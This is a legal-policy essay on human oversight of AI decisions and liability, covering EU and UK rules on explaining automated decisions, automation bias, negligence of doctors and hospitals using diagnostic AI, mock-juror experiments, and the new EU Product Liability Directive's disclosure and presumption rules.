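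The agency can tell the applicant that she would have scored 53 without the phone bills. It may not know whether 53 would have been enough, because the bank sets the threshold and may have its own rules on income and debt. The bank, in turn, doesn't know how much the bills affected her score. She needs information from both to see that the bills decided her case, and neither Article 15 nor Article 86 clearly obliges either company to put it together for her. If she can do so herself, she can have the agency correct its records and then reapply.

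### Britain and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 drops the general prohibition on letting a machine make significant decisions alone, though tighter limits apply where companies use sensitive data such as health records. Companies must tell people about these decisions, let them object and offer human intervention. A decision is exempt from these rules only if a human was meaningfully involved in it, and any assessment of that involvement must consider how far profiling determined the result.

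California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, recognise human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the decision counts as automated, and the person affected can ask how the system reached it and in many cases opt out. This gives a company a reason to train its reviewers, because competent review frees the company from other duties. Much ordinary bank lending falls outside the regulations because federal law governs the data, so borrowers who are refused rely mainly on the lender's older duty to state the principal reasons for refusal.

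### Oversight without the capacity for it

Critics have long objected that people cannot provide the oversight such laws require. The policy researcher Ben Green made this argument in 2022 after examining 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He also argued that the policies helped to legitimise faulty systems by making it seem that a human was in control.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) makes a related argument about the draft AI Act: many systems produce too many outputs for people to check them all, and the worst errors may be too rare to show up in a sample. If one output in 1,000 is seriously wrong, a reviewer who checks 300 at random has about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no serious error. People may also react too slowly to prevent the harm. Kretschmer and colleagues would rely more on liability.

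The AI Act requires the provider to tell the overseer what the system can and cannot do, and the deployer to train and support her. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the Act divides this work sensibly. Automation bias depends partly on the system's design, which the provider controls. It also depends on the overseer's workload, training, tiredness and accountability for the result, over which the deployer has far more influence. Yet Article 14 makes only the provider responsible for enabling her to remain aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will simply attach a notice. They think courts should read the article as requiring measures that make the bias less likely, and that technical standards should refer to current research on it.

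A notice may still help, as the research on permanent warnings suggests, but a doctor who knows all about automation bias has only twenty seconds for the review. The information duties aim to make each minute of review more productive, but the deployer decides how many minutes to allow. Explanations often failed to make review more productive in experiments, so the reply to the critics is weaker than it first appears.

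It would also be hard to prove that oversight had failed. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision cannot establish bias, and that for many decisions nobody knows what the right result would have been. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. A hospital can find out more, because later diagnoses show which scans its doctors misjudged, and it could also test the doctors with planted errors. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires the hospital to measure how many errors its doctors catch.

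Companies also have to find someone to oversee automated decisions. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says who this person is or exactly how to meet the requirement, and that many companies choose someone who already works there.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), is more concerned about who bears responsibility. It found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee wants a dedicated AI law that makes those best able to prevent harm responsible for doing so. This would not always be the developer, because only the hospital can give the doctor more than twenty seconds, even if the company that built the diagnostic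 system can improve its explanations.

### Who holds the evidence

In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU made the agency responsible for explaining the score because the agency had the information. Article 86 makes the deployer responsible, although the provider often has the information. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes how little a deployer may know. Several companies can contribute to one decision, for example by supplying the model, the data and the software around it. The deployer's logs often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds that shaped the result.

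Article 13 does not solve this problem, because instructions for use do not explain how the system treated a particular applicant. The bank could demand a contract that requires the provider to keep every version and help explain contested outputs, but a small bank may lack the bargaining power to get one. Suppose a bank without such a contract refuses a loan in March, the provider replaces the model in June, and the applicant asks for an explanation in September. The bank can then give her the loan officer's notes, and perhaps an account of what the new model would have decided.

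## When is a deployer negligent for following or ignoring an AI system?

When a doctor accepts an AI system's wrong "clear", a court can ask whether she was careless with the scan and whether the hospital was careless in choosing the system or organising her work. The hospital's own conduct matters especially in Germany, where an enterprise is liable in tort for harm its staff cause only if it was itself at fault, although the law presumes that it was (Mayrhofer, 2025, *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*). French law is stricter towards employers. Mayrhofer argues that an enterprise has to select, instruct and supervise both its staff and its AI systems, and to coordinate their work. It need not prevent every error, because Germany's Federal Court of Justice requires only possible and reasonable measures. If explanations enable a doctor to catch errors she would otherwise miss,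 it becomes reasonable to expect her to catch them.

### Choosing a system

Hacker and colleagues (2020) examined whether negligence law already pushes doctors and managers towards explainable systems. They start from the rule that a hospital need not buy the best equipment on the market, since it would go bankrupt if it had to replace its X-ray machines whenever a more precise one appeared. But its equipment must still meet the state of the art, and that standard rises as better products are shown to work.

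Hacker and his colleagues think a hospital may use an opaque system only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the errors that go undetected because the doctor can't check the system's reasons. Suppose an opaque system wrongly clears 6 of every 100 patients with a tumour and the doctor catches one of these errors, so 5 remain. An explainable system wrongly clears 8, but its reasons let her catch 4, so 4 remain and the hospital should choose it. If the reasons let her catch only 2, 6 remain and the opaque system is the careful choice. They think the hospital must choose the explainable system when both are equally accurate, and should choose the more accurate one when doctors can recognise wrong outputs without being given reasons.

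A hospital can also be negligent for not using AI, but the conditions are stricter. Independent studies must consistently show that the system outperforms doctors, including in real clinics. The system must also be reasonably priced for the hospital and fit into the way doctors work. A practice too small to afford such a system would have to refer its patients elsewhere. Hacker and his colleagues think a system normally fits into medical work only if doctors can examine its reasons, so a hospital may be allowed to use an opaque system without being required to. They make an exception for opaque systems that are extremely good at one task, such as finding more than 95 per cent of tumours, provided the hospital has a procedure for disagreements, for example review by a panel of specialists.

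They apply similar reasoning to managers who use AI to value a company before a merger. Courts in Germany and the United States rarely second-guess such business decisions, but they check whether the managers informed themselves properly. Hacker therefore advises managers to document why they chose a particular model. The advice also suits hospitals, because a hospital that had recorded how many errors its doctors caught with each system could show a court that it had compared the systems.

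The legal test is sensible, but Hacker and his colleagues mostly assumed that explanations make errors easier to detect. Later experiments suggest that the typical explanation mainly makes people accept more of a system's output. If this also holds for the hospital's doctors, the same test favours the more accurate system.

### What explainability costs in accuracy

Hacker and his colleagues also measured the trade-off on a simple task, recognising spam text messages. They trained seven types of model on a set of 5,574 messages, holding out 1,839 for testing.

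| Type of model | How easily a person can follow the whole model | Messages classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Low | 98.5% |
| Support vector machine | Medium | 98.3% |
| Logistic regression | Medium | 97.8% |
| Naive Bayes | High | 97.7% |
| Random forest | Low | 97.6% |
| Decision tree | High | 96.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | Medium | 94.8% |

Naive Bayes relies on how often each word occurs in spam and in other messages. The word "FREE" in capitals occurred 134 times in spam and once elsewhere, so the model's reason for flagging a message is easy to state. Naive Bayes did slightly better than the random forest, which is much harder to follow, and misclassified about 15 more messages than the neural network. These small differences should be judged against the 86.6 per cent accuracy of a program that never flagged anything.

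The experiment shows that a model can be explainable without losing much accuracy. Hacker and his colleagues acknowledge that they picked an easy problem and that the trade-off may be real for complex ones such as image recognition, so the experiment provides little evidence about scans. A court should want accuracy figures for the task at hand. In a negligence case about a scan, neither side could rely on a general claim about whether opaque models are better.

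Diagnostic AI has become common since 2020. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) reports that the American regulator's list of authorised AI-enabled medical devices reached 1,614 in June 2026. Many of them entered the market with little or no publicly reported clinical evaluation, so a hospital might struggle to show that they meet Hacker's requirement of independent studies. Language models have also made explanations easy to produce, so a provider can now attach fluent reasons to an opaque system's outputs without replacing the system with a simpler, less accurate one. A hospital's choice is therefore often between explanations that a doctor can check and explanations that only sound good.

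### Following an opaque system

Hacker and his colleagues would protect a doctor who overrides a system for sound professional reasons, even if the system turns out to have been right. Negligence depends on how she acted, not on the outcome. She is negligent for following a wrong output only if the reasons for rejecting it were obvious enough to a professional, for instance because the patient was very unlike those in the training data. They conclude that blindly following the system does not minimise a doctor's liability.

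Wei and colleagues think that liability gives a doctor reason to always agree with an opaque system, which they call an "Oracle". Let *p* be the system's accuracy, *L* the full liability for a harmed patient and *s* the share of it that falls on a doctor who agreed with a wrong output. This share may be small, because the doctor can argue that a system which reached the same conclusion is evidence that she was not careless, or that a defective product misled her. If she disagrees with a correct output, she has no such excuse and pays *L*. Always agreeing therefore costs her (1 − *p*)*sL* per case on average, and always disagreeing costs *pL*. Agreeing is cheaper whenever *p* exceeds *s*/(1 + *s*). This threshold is never more than 0.5, so any system accurate enough for a hospital to buy would exceed it.

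Wei and colleagues call this a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors act to avoid lawsuits rather than to help patients. Familiar examples are ordering unnecessary tests and turning away high-risk patients. Following an opaque system would be harder to detect than either, because the doctor's decision would look the same as if she had thought about it.

The comparison is artificial, since no doctor would disagree with every output. But a doctor who reads the scan herself and overrides the system occasionally still faces a milder form of the bias. Each error she catches reduces her liability by *sL*, and each false override increases it by *L*. If *s* is one half, checking reduces her liability only if she catches more than two errors for every false override. Patients, however, benefit as soon as she catches more than one, assuming both mistakes are equally harmful. The bias would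 disappear if courts followed Hacker's rule and excused reasoned overrides.

### Following an explainable system

Wei and colleagues expect the doctor to bear the whole liability for a wrong decision when the system is fully explainable, which they call the "AI Colleague". She could examine the system's reasons as she would another doctor's, so she should have noticed if they were wrong and accepted them if they were right. Wei and colleagues represent her diligence by *k* and the system's explainability by *E*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In their model, she catches a share *kpE* of the system's errors and wrongly rejects a share (1 − *k*)(1 − *pE*) of its correct outputs.

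If she always agrees, her expected liability is (1 − *p*)*L*. If she assesses each output independently, it is:

(1 − *kpE*)(1 − *p*)*L* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *pE*)*pL*

The first term covers the errors she misses and the second her false overrides. Independent assessment is better for her once *k* exceeds this threshold:

(1 − *pE*) / ((1 − *p*)*E* + 1 − *pE*)

| Accuracy of the system | Threshold at *E* = 0.5 | Threshold at *E* = 0.8 | Threshold at *E* = 1 |
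|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| *p* = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Wei and colleagues emphasise that with better explanations, less diligent doctors also gain from checking. The lower row points to a difficulty for their argument, because unless explanations are perfect, a more accurate system makes checking worthwhile only for the most diligent doctors. The rest are again better off agreeing with the system every time.

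The thresholds depend heavily on the functions, which Wei and colleagues assume rather than measure. Because *p* appears in *kpE*, a more accurate system's errors are easier to spot in the model. A perfectly diligent doctor with perfect explanations would catch 70 per cent of the errors made by a system with 70 per cent accuracy, and 95 per cent of those made by a system with 95 per cent accuracy. The opposite is more plausible, because a very accurate system has probably stopped making the obvious mistakes and reviewers find it harder to stay alert when errors are rare. If *p* is removed from both functions, the thresholds for a system with 70 per cent accuracy become 0.70 at *E* = 0.5 and zero at *E* = 1.

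The functions also exclude misleading explanations, since a higher *E* always helps the doctor. Real explanations can hurt. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested 257 medical students and found that explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 when it was wrong. In another experiment, in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, clinicians did best with the prediction alone.

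### Would a doctor want explanations?

Wei and colleagues' formulas can be used to compare a doctor's liability under the two systems, although they do not make the comparison themselves. At 70 per cent accuracy, a perfectly diligent doctor with perfect explanations misses 30 per cent of the system's errors, so her expected liability is 0.3 × 0.3 × *L*, or 0.09*L*. A doctor who always follows an equally accurate opaque system has an expected liability of 0.3*sL*. If *s* is 0.2, for example, that is 0.06*L*. Whenever *s* is below 0.3, she is better off with the opaque system, although it harms 30 patients in every 100 instead of 9. A hospital that pays its doctors' damages would have the same incentive.

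The size of *s* depends partly on whether victims can hold the provider liable. Wei and colleagues cite an evaluation that found only 547 product liability cases across 25 EU member states between 2000 and 2016. They suspect that patients who find it too hard to prove a defect will sue the doctor or hospital instead. If those claims succeed, *s* is close to 1 and doctors should welcome explanations. If they fail because the doctor followed the system's recommendation, *s* is low and the patient bears the loss.

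The calculation also overstates the diligent doctor's liability. Under negligence she should not be liable for the 9 errors that even a perfectly careful doctor would have missed. If courts could always identify such errors, she would expect no liability and would prefer explanations at any value of *s*. If they wrongly blamed her for half of them, she would prefer the opaque system only when *s* was below 0.15. Courts might blame her wrongly because an explanation can make the mistake look obvious afterwards. A lawyer can show the court one sentence of it and ask why she didn't question it, even though she may have read forty others that morning.

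A physician could also decline to use AI at all, an option missing from Wei and colleagues' model. Luan and colleagues include it in a model of liability for discrimination. A 2024 American rule prohibits healthcare providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through clinical algorithms. In the model, a physician pays a penalty if she follows a wrong output about a disadvantaged patient from a system that is less accurate for that group. A moderate penalty leads her to consult the system less for those patients, even when it would have helped them. As the penalty rises further, she uses it more again, because its developer invests in making it accurate for the disadvantaged group. The model leaves out malpractice and explanations. But if explanations exposed doctors to more liability, some might similarly stop consulting the system in difficult cases, where a second opinion is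 most useful.

### When the explanation is misleading

Wei and colleagues hold the provider responsible when an explanation does not match how the system reached its output and a diligent doctor could not have noticed. The mismatch can make a wrong output look right or a right one look wrong. Suppose again that the system cleared a scan because of its border but cited a 5.5-millimetre nodule, and the doctor found the measurement correct. She checked the reason she was given, so the provider should be liable. If the nodule had measured nine millimetres, she could have found the error with a few clicks, and accepting the explanation would probably have been negligent. A doctor who receives no explanation from a system that normally supplies one should recognise that something has gone wrong and act on it.

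This division gives providers a reason, largely unrelated to safety, to add explanations. Wei and colleagues observe that once a system is accurate enough for certification, explainability matters more to its manufacturer than further accuracy, because it transfers control, and with it responsibility, to the doctor. They regard this transfer as a benefit, but a provider also gets it from an explanation that only looks checkable, as long as nobody discovers that the explanation is unfaithful. The rule therefore works only if courts can find out how the system really reached its output.

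The hospital may also be at fault. If the provider disclosed that 40 per cent of the explanations for wrong outputs fail a faithfulness test, a hospital that told its doctors to rely on the explanations would struggle to show that it had instructed its staff properly.

### Reviewers who lack control

Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed when an automated system she had little control over fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company behind it. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the idea to the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The system had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, was streaming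 a television programme. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

Htin sees the driver's distraction as the predictable result of asking someone to watch a system that nearly always works. That is fair, but the driver could still be to blame, since a person can avoid watching television even if she can't stay fully alert for hours. Because Uber settled with the family, we learn less from the case about who should pay than about who is blamed. People may not always blame the human most. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes conflicting experiments. In one, people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both had made a mistake, and in another they blamed automated drivers more. When asked about compensation for harm caused by machines, people expected developers to pay more than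 users.

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, worries about the opposite outcome, in which nobody is liable. Most AI systems advise people rather than act alone, so he thinks courts will usually ask whether the user was negligent. But no theory of negligence makes someone liable for harm that greater care could not have prevented. If a system finds patterns that people cannot see, a user often cannot tell its errors from its successes. People also have limited attention, the software introduces new security weaknesses, and errors may fall more heavily on some groups. Selbst fears that AI could reduce the number of injuries but leave the remaining victims without a claim.

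Suppose doctors working alone miss 12 tumours a year, 6 of them through carelessness. With an AI system they miss only 6, but no doctor could reasonably have noticed any of these errors. Fewer patients are harmed, but none can recover damages for negligence, whereas 6 could before. Someone who sees liability only as deterrence might accept this, but Selbst cares more about compensating the injured. He thinks negligence law will need at least a legal requirement that systems be interpretable and transparent. Courts normally adapt as people become familiar with a technology, but he doubts they will here, because companies keep their systems secret, change them quickly and use them in very different settings.

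His argument is stronger for the doctor than for the hospital. The doctor cannot foresee which scan the system will get wrong, but the hospital knows it will get some wrong and can measure how many. The hospital can then choose another system, schedule longer reviews or order a different test for patients at high risk. Htin suggests that when a system detects what human eyes cannot see, the burden of checking it becomes practically infinite and the Hand formula breaks down. That is true of examining the same scan more closely, but a biopsy or a second type of scan has a finite cost. The patient has no negligence claim against the hospital only if it took all the measures worth taking.

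To locate control more precisely, Silva Urdaneta, whose work on Spanish and French law Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) presents, proposes four conditions. Reviewers have effective control only if they have:

- access to the relevant information
- a functional understanding of the system
- a real possibility of contradicting it
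- effective power to intervene.

A doctor who sees only the word "clear" may lack the information she needs to assess the result. If she has twenty seconds per scan and must justify every override to her head of department, she cannot realistically contradict the system. If the system removes cleared scans from her list before she sees them, she cannot intervene. Explanations can help with the first two conditions, but they do not remove the requirement to justify every override. A hospital could therefore buy a perfectly explainable system and still leave its doctors without control.

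A missing condition does not automatically make the hospital or the provider liable. The court has to ask who controlled it. The hospital sets the doctor's schedule, while the provider decides what the screen shows. If both left her without what she needed, both may be liable. She may still be partly at fault if she had a realistic way to report the problem and didn't use it.

### Whether better oversight would have helped

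The patient also has to show that the fault caused her harm, and an otherwise convincing claim about explanations can fail for this reason. In the numerical example with five minutes of review, the doctor misses 61 per cent of the system's errors without explanations and 37 per cent with them. Suppose the patient proves that the hospital was negligent in buying an opaque system. There is still only about a 39 per cent chance that the doctor would have caught the error she missed if she had had explanations, assuming that explanations never cause her to miss an error she would otherwise have caught. American courts normally require the patient to show that the fault more likely than not caused the harm, so the patient would lose.

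If each review had lasted seven minutes, the chance would be just over 50 per cent and the patient could win. So the less time a hospital gives its doctors, the safer it is from a claim about the lack of explanations. But the patient's lawyer should then challenge the schedule instead, because that claim is stronger. If the doctor had taken 39 minutes, the best review time without explanations, she would almost certainly have found the error she missed after five.

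Where courts compensate for a lost chance, she could recover something either way. Suppose the delay reduced her probability of recovery by 20 percentage points and a court values the full damage at €500,000. If the court also accounted for the 39 per cent chance that explanations would have prevented the delay, it would award her about €39,000. Silva Urdaneta includes loss of chance among the ways to establish causation when oversight was deficient. The doctrine suits cases about explanations well, because explanations change the probability of catching an error but rarely guarantee it. However, the court would need an estimate of that probability, and few hospitals have measured it.

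### When breaking a regulation counts as negligence

Silva Urdaneta treats the AI Act's oversight articles as relevant to the standard of care, but does not think a breach creates liability by itself. A hospital that lets an untrained doctor oversee the diagnostic system breaches Article 26, but if no training would have helped her see the tumour, the breach caused no harm and the patient recovers nothing for it. Some legal systems give a breach more weight. Many American courts treat the violation of a safety statute as negligence in itself if the statute was meant to prevent that type of accident, and German law has a similar rule for statutes that protect individuals. Lawyers will dispute whether such rules cover the AI Act's oversight duties, and even if they do, the victim would still have to prove causation.

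The AI Act's delays and exemptions do not lower the standard of care in negligence. A hospital with an exempt system still has to take reasonable care, and a patient could cite the Act's articles as a description of what careful hospitals do.

Complying with written rules is not a complete defence either. Wei and colleagues note that a doctor who follows medical guidelines starts from a stronger position but can still be liable. According to Mayrhofer, written standards usually don't cover every situation, particularly when the technology changes quickly. If a hospital's policy requires doctors to "critically assess every output" but its schedule allows them twenty seconds for each, a court that looked only at the policy would find nothing wrong.

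Htin would give standards more weight. He wants courts to presume that a developer was negligent when its system causes unexplained harm, unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Texas already protects developers who follow the framework of the American standards agency NIST or a comparable one. Htin would also give deployers their own duties, such as training staff on how the system fails and making them record their reasoning before they see its output.

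Htin goes too far in treating it as a breach of duty to deploy a black box in a high-stakes setting without aids such as uncertainty scores and saliency maps. In Jabbour's trial, clinicians mostly could not use saliency maps to recognise a biased model. If courts treated a missing map as negligence, hospitals would buy maps whether or not they helped. Courts would do better to ask whether the hospital tested whether its doctors could catch errors with the aids it gave them.

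### How jurors and doctors judge

In American malpractice trials, a jury usually decides whether the doctor acted reasonably. There are few real cases about medical AI, so researchers have presented hypothetical cases to people who could serve as jurors. Price and colleagues predicted in 2019 that tort law would discourage doctors from following AI advice that departs from standard care. Tobia and colleagues tested this in 2021 and found that mock jurors did not penalise doctors for following such advice.

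Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who suffered harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. They gave these average ratings:

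| Participants | Accepted standard dose | Rejected standard dose | Accepted non-standard dose | Rejected non-standard dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American laypeople | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 1,358 German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| 248 German doctors | 6.03 | 5.31 | about 6.1 | 5.79 |

All three groups judged the doctor most harshly when he rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose, and so went against both the AI and normal practice. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, they rated accepting and rejecting it similarly. Tacconelli and colleagues call these ratings statistically equivalent, but their test counted any difference of less than half a standard deviation as equivalent. Among the Americans, that is about 0.8 points, which is larger than the 0.71-point difference between accepting and rejecting the standard dose. The measured difference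 of 0.13 points is small, but calling the ratings equivalent overstates the precision of the test.

German doctors were more lenient than laypeople overall. They rated accepting the non-standard dose as highly as accepting the standard one, so a court-appointed expert might give AI advice considerable weight. However, the doctors came from academic hospitals and may have had less experience of malpractice cases than court experts. The online samples also shrank a great deal, with nearly half of the American participants failing attention checks or dropping out.

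Radiologists face a similar penalty for disagreeing with a system that was right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 participants. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Nearly three quarters of participants sided with the patient when an AI system had found the bleeding, compared with about 56 per cent when the case did not mention AI and 50 per cent when the AI had also missed it.

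These figures give a rough estimate of *s*. A doctor who agrees with a wrong "clear" loses in about half the cases, and one who overrides a correct warning loses in about three quarters. Her expected liability for agreeing is therefore about two thirds of that for overriding. This ratio is well above 0.3, which suggests that agreeing with an opaque system protects doctors less than Wei and colleagues fear. But jurors in a real trial deliberate together and also decide damages, and a hospital's insurer may settle before they hear the case.

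When the AI had also missed the bleeding, telling participants how often its negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein suspects that without this information, people think of AI as practically infallible. An error rate is easy to provide and can strongly affect how jurors judge a doctor, even though it is not an explanation.

Whether a radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result also matters to jurors. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI warning of bleeding. If he had read the scan only once, after seeing the warning, 74.7 per cent sided with the patient. If he had read it once without AI and again with it, 52.9 per cent did. The patient's injury and the radiologist's final decision were the same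 in both cases. Jurors apparently gave him credit for forming his own view, which is partly what Hacker's rule would require. AJMC (2026) points out that nobody knows whether a double reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses an abnormality.

None of these experiments varied whether the AI explained its output, so they did not test Wei and colleagues' central prediction that explanations increase the doctor's liability. An experiment could easily do so by showing some participants an AI output of only "clear" and others an output with a wrong but plausible reason, then asking both groups whether the doctor who accepted the output was negligent.

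Doctors already worry about how courts will judge their use of AI. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists surveyed were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI. All ten physicians quoted in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) feared that doctors would rely on AI without thinking, which could be negligent. One also wondered how a record of accepting or rejecting the AI's advice would affect liability. Clinicians interviewed for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) had similar concerns about disagreeing with recommendations recorded in the patient's file.

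A hospital could respond by recording the doctor's own reading before she sees the AI's output, and then her reasons for the final decision. The file would show that she had formed an independent view and, if she departed from the system, why. The hospital should also ask for reasons when she accepts an output, because if only overrides require a written justification, a busy doctor will find it quicker to agree.

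## Does explainability help victims prove their claims?

The patient has to prove her case, but the hospital and the provider hold nearly all the evidence. The third premise of the argument for explainability is that explanations make such cases easier to prove. How much they help depends on which fact she is trying to prove and what the court will presume in her favour.

### Where opacity blocks a claim

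A patient first has to learn that an AI system was used in her care. She may know only that a doctor said her scan was clear. Even a good explanation on the doctor's screen does not help her at this stage, because she has no reason to ask for it. A line in her medical record disclosing the system's use would be enough. The AI Act will require deployers to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about them, but this duty does not cover ordinary diagnosis.

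She then has to find out what was wrong with the product or with somebody's conduct. The missed tumour alone doesn't prove a fault, since even an excellent system misses some. To prove a design flaw, she mainly needs information about the whole system, such as which scans the company trained it on and how often it fails for different patients and machines. A local explanation can give her expert a starting point, such as the six-millimetre threshold. A coloured map of influential regions would rarely help, because it doesn't show whether the company could have built a safer system. If the fault was the hospital's schedule of twenty seconds per scan, no explanation of the output will reveal it.

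Suppose the provider trained the system on too few scans of sick patients from portable machines. To prove causation, the patient must show that this produced the wrong "clear" result, that the doctor relied on that result, and that earlier treatment would have helped. Her expert can test whether removing the machine's border from the image changes the output, which would help explain the wrong result. To prove the doctor's reliance, she needs a log of what the doctor saw and when. Only medical evidence can show how the eight-month delay affected the tumour.

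Opacity also makes it hard to choose a defendant. The border may have misled the system because the provider's training data were poor, because another company supplied faulty image-processing software, or because the hospital used a machine that the system's instructions excluded. A faithful explanation would point to the border, but the victim would need development records and the instructions to tell these possibilities apart. Suing the wrong defendant is expensive in countries where the loser pays the winner's legal costs.

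### What the new Product Liability Directive changes

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes it easier to choose a defendant. The manufacturer is liable for any defective component it built into its product, so the patient does not have to find out whose software failed. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue its importer or authorised representative. A mistake by the doctor does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although the manufacturer may be able to recover part of that from the hospital under national law.

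Under Article 9, once the claimant has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the provider to present the evidence in an easily understandable way if the effort is proportionate. In its survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the law firm Reed Smith expects that companies may have to compile and organise material instead of handing over documents as they are.

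However, Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has. A provider that never tested its system on portable machines has no results to disclose, and the article does not clearly oblige it to run tests or generate explanations for the lawsuit. Article 9 also applies only to product liability claims, and the hospital is not a defendant in such a claim unless, for example, it developed the system itself. The patient must therefore rely on national procedure to get the doctor's schedule and the hospital's logs.

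Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the patient, but the court presumes a defect or causation in these situations:

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The provider did not disclose the evidence it had to | Defect | It withholds its test results |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | The instructions omit a known weakness that the law requires them to state |
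| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | Defect | The system returns another patient's result |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect | Causation | A system that misses tumours leads to late treatment |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | An opaque system fails unusually often on one type of scan |

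The provider can rebut each presumption. None of them covers the damage itself, so the patient must always prove that she was harmed.

The presumption for failing to disclose gives providers a strong reason to keep and produce records. The presumption for breaking a safety rule could eventually let victims use the AI Act's information duties to support their claims. If a provider failed to supply what Article 13 of that Act requires, a patient could argue that the court must presume a defect. Until those duties apply to diagnostic systems, she would have to rely on the rules for medical devices.

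The rule for technically complex cases addresses opacity most directly. Opacity can satisfy the rule's condition that proof is excessively difficult, but the patient must also show that a defect or a causal link is likely. How much the rule helps depends on the country's usual standard of proof. A German judge must ordinarily be convinced of a fact without reasonable doubt, so showing that it is likely is much easier. In Ireland, a claimant already wins if her account is more probable than not, so the rule may change little.

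### How far member states have got

The directive binds companies only through national laws, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) writes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules will cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Januschewsky (2026) complains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December.

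If a state is late, patients will mostly depend on its older law. Products that reached the market before 9 December also stay under the 1985 directive everywhere in the EU. That directive contains neither the disclosure duty nor these presumptions, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software sold on its own. A patient harmed in 2027 by a diagnostic system the hospital bought in 2025 may therefore gain nothing from the reform.

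The national laws will also differ in places. Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", although the directive generally forbids states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules than its own. Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether the lower threshold is lawful. Belgium's government has acknowledged that Article 9 goes beyond the country's existing rules on producing documents.

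### The patient's claim against the provider

Suppose the new rules apply and the system is opaque. The patient has the hospital's record of the "clear" result and an expert who can see the tumour on the old scan. This evidence should make her claim plausible, so the court orders the provider to disclose its test results. The results (the numbers here are invented) show that the system misses 6 per cent of tumours on ordinary scans and 20 per cent on scans from portable machines. The hospital used a portable machine, and the instructions do not mention this weakness.

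If the system had done as well on portable machines as on others, it would have found about 14 of every 20 tumours it missed on them. There is therefore roughly a 70 per cent chance that this weakness caused the error in her case, assuming the tumours in both groups were equally hard to see. A German court would not normally treat 70 per cent as proof, but it could well find the causal link likely. Since nobody can say why the opaque system cleared this scan, she also has a good argument that proof is excessively difficult. If the system missed only 10 per cent of tumours on portable machines, the chance would be 40 per cent, and she would need other evidence.

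She can win without an explanation because the provider tested its system and recorded the results by type of machine. The provider could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the system also clears her scan when someone removes the border. It could also use the defence in Article 11 that protects a manufacturer if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence would be weak here because ordinary testing revealed the problem. It will also get weaker as explanation methods improve, because those methods are part of scientific and technical knowledge. Finland plans to keep excluding the defence altogether.

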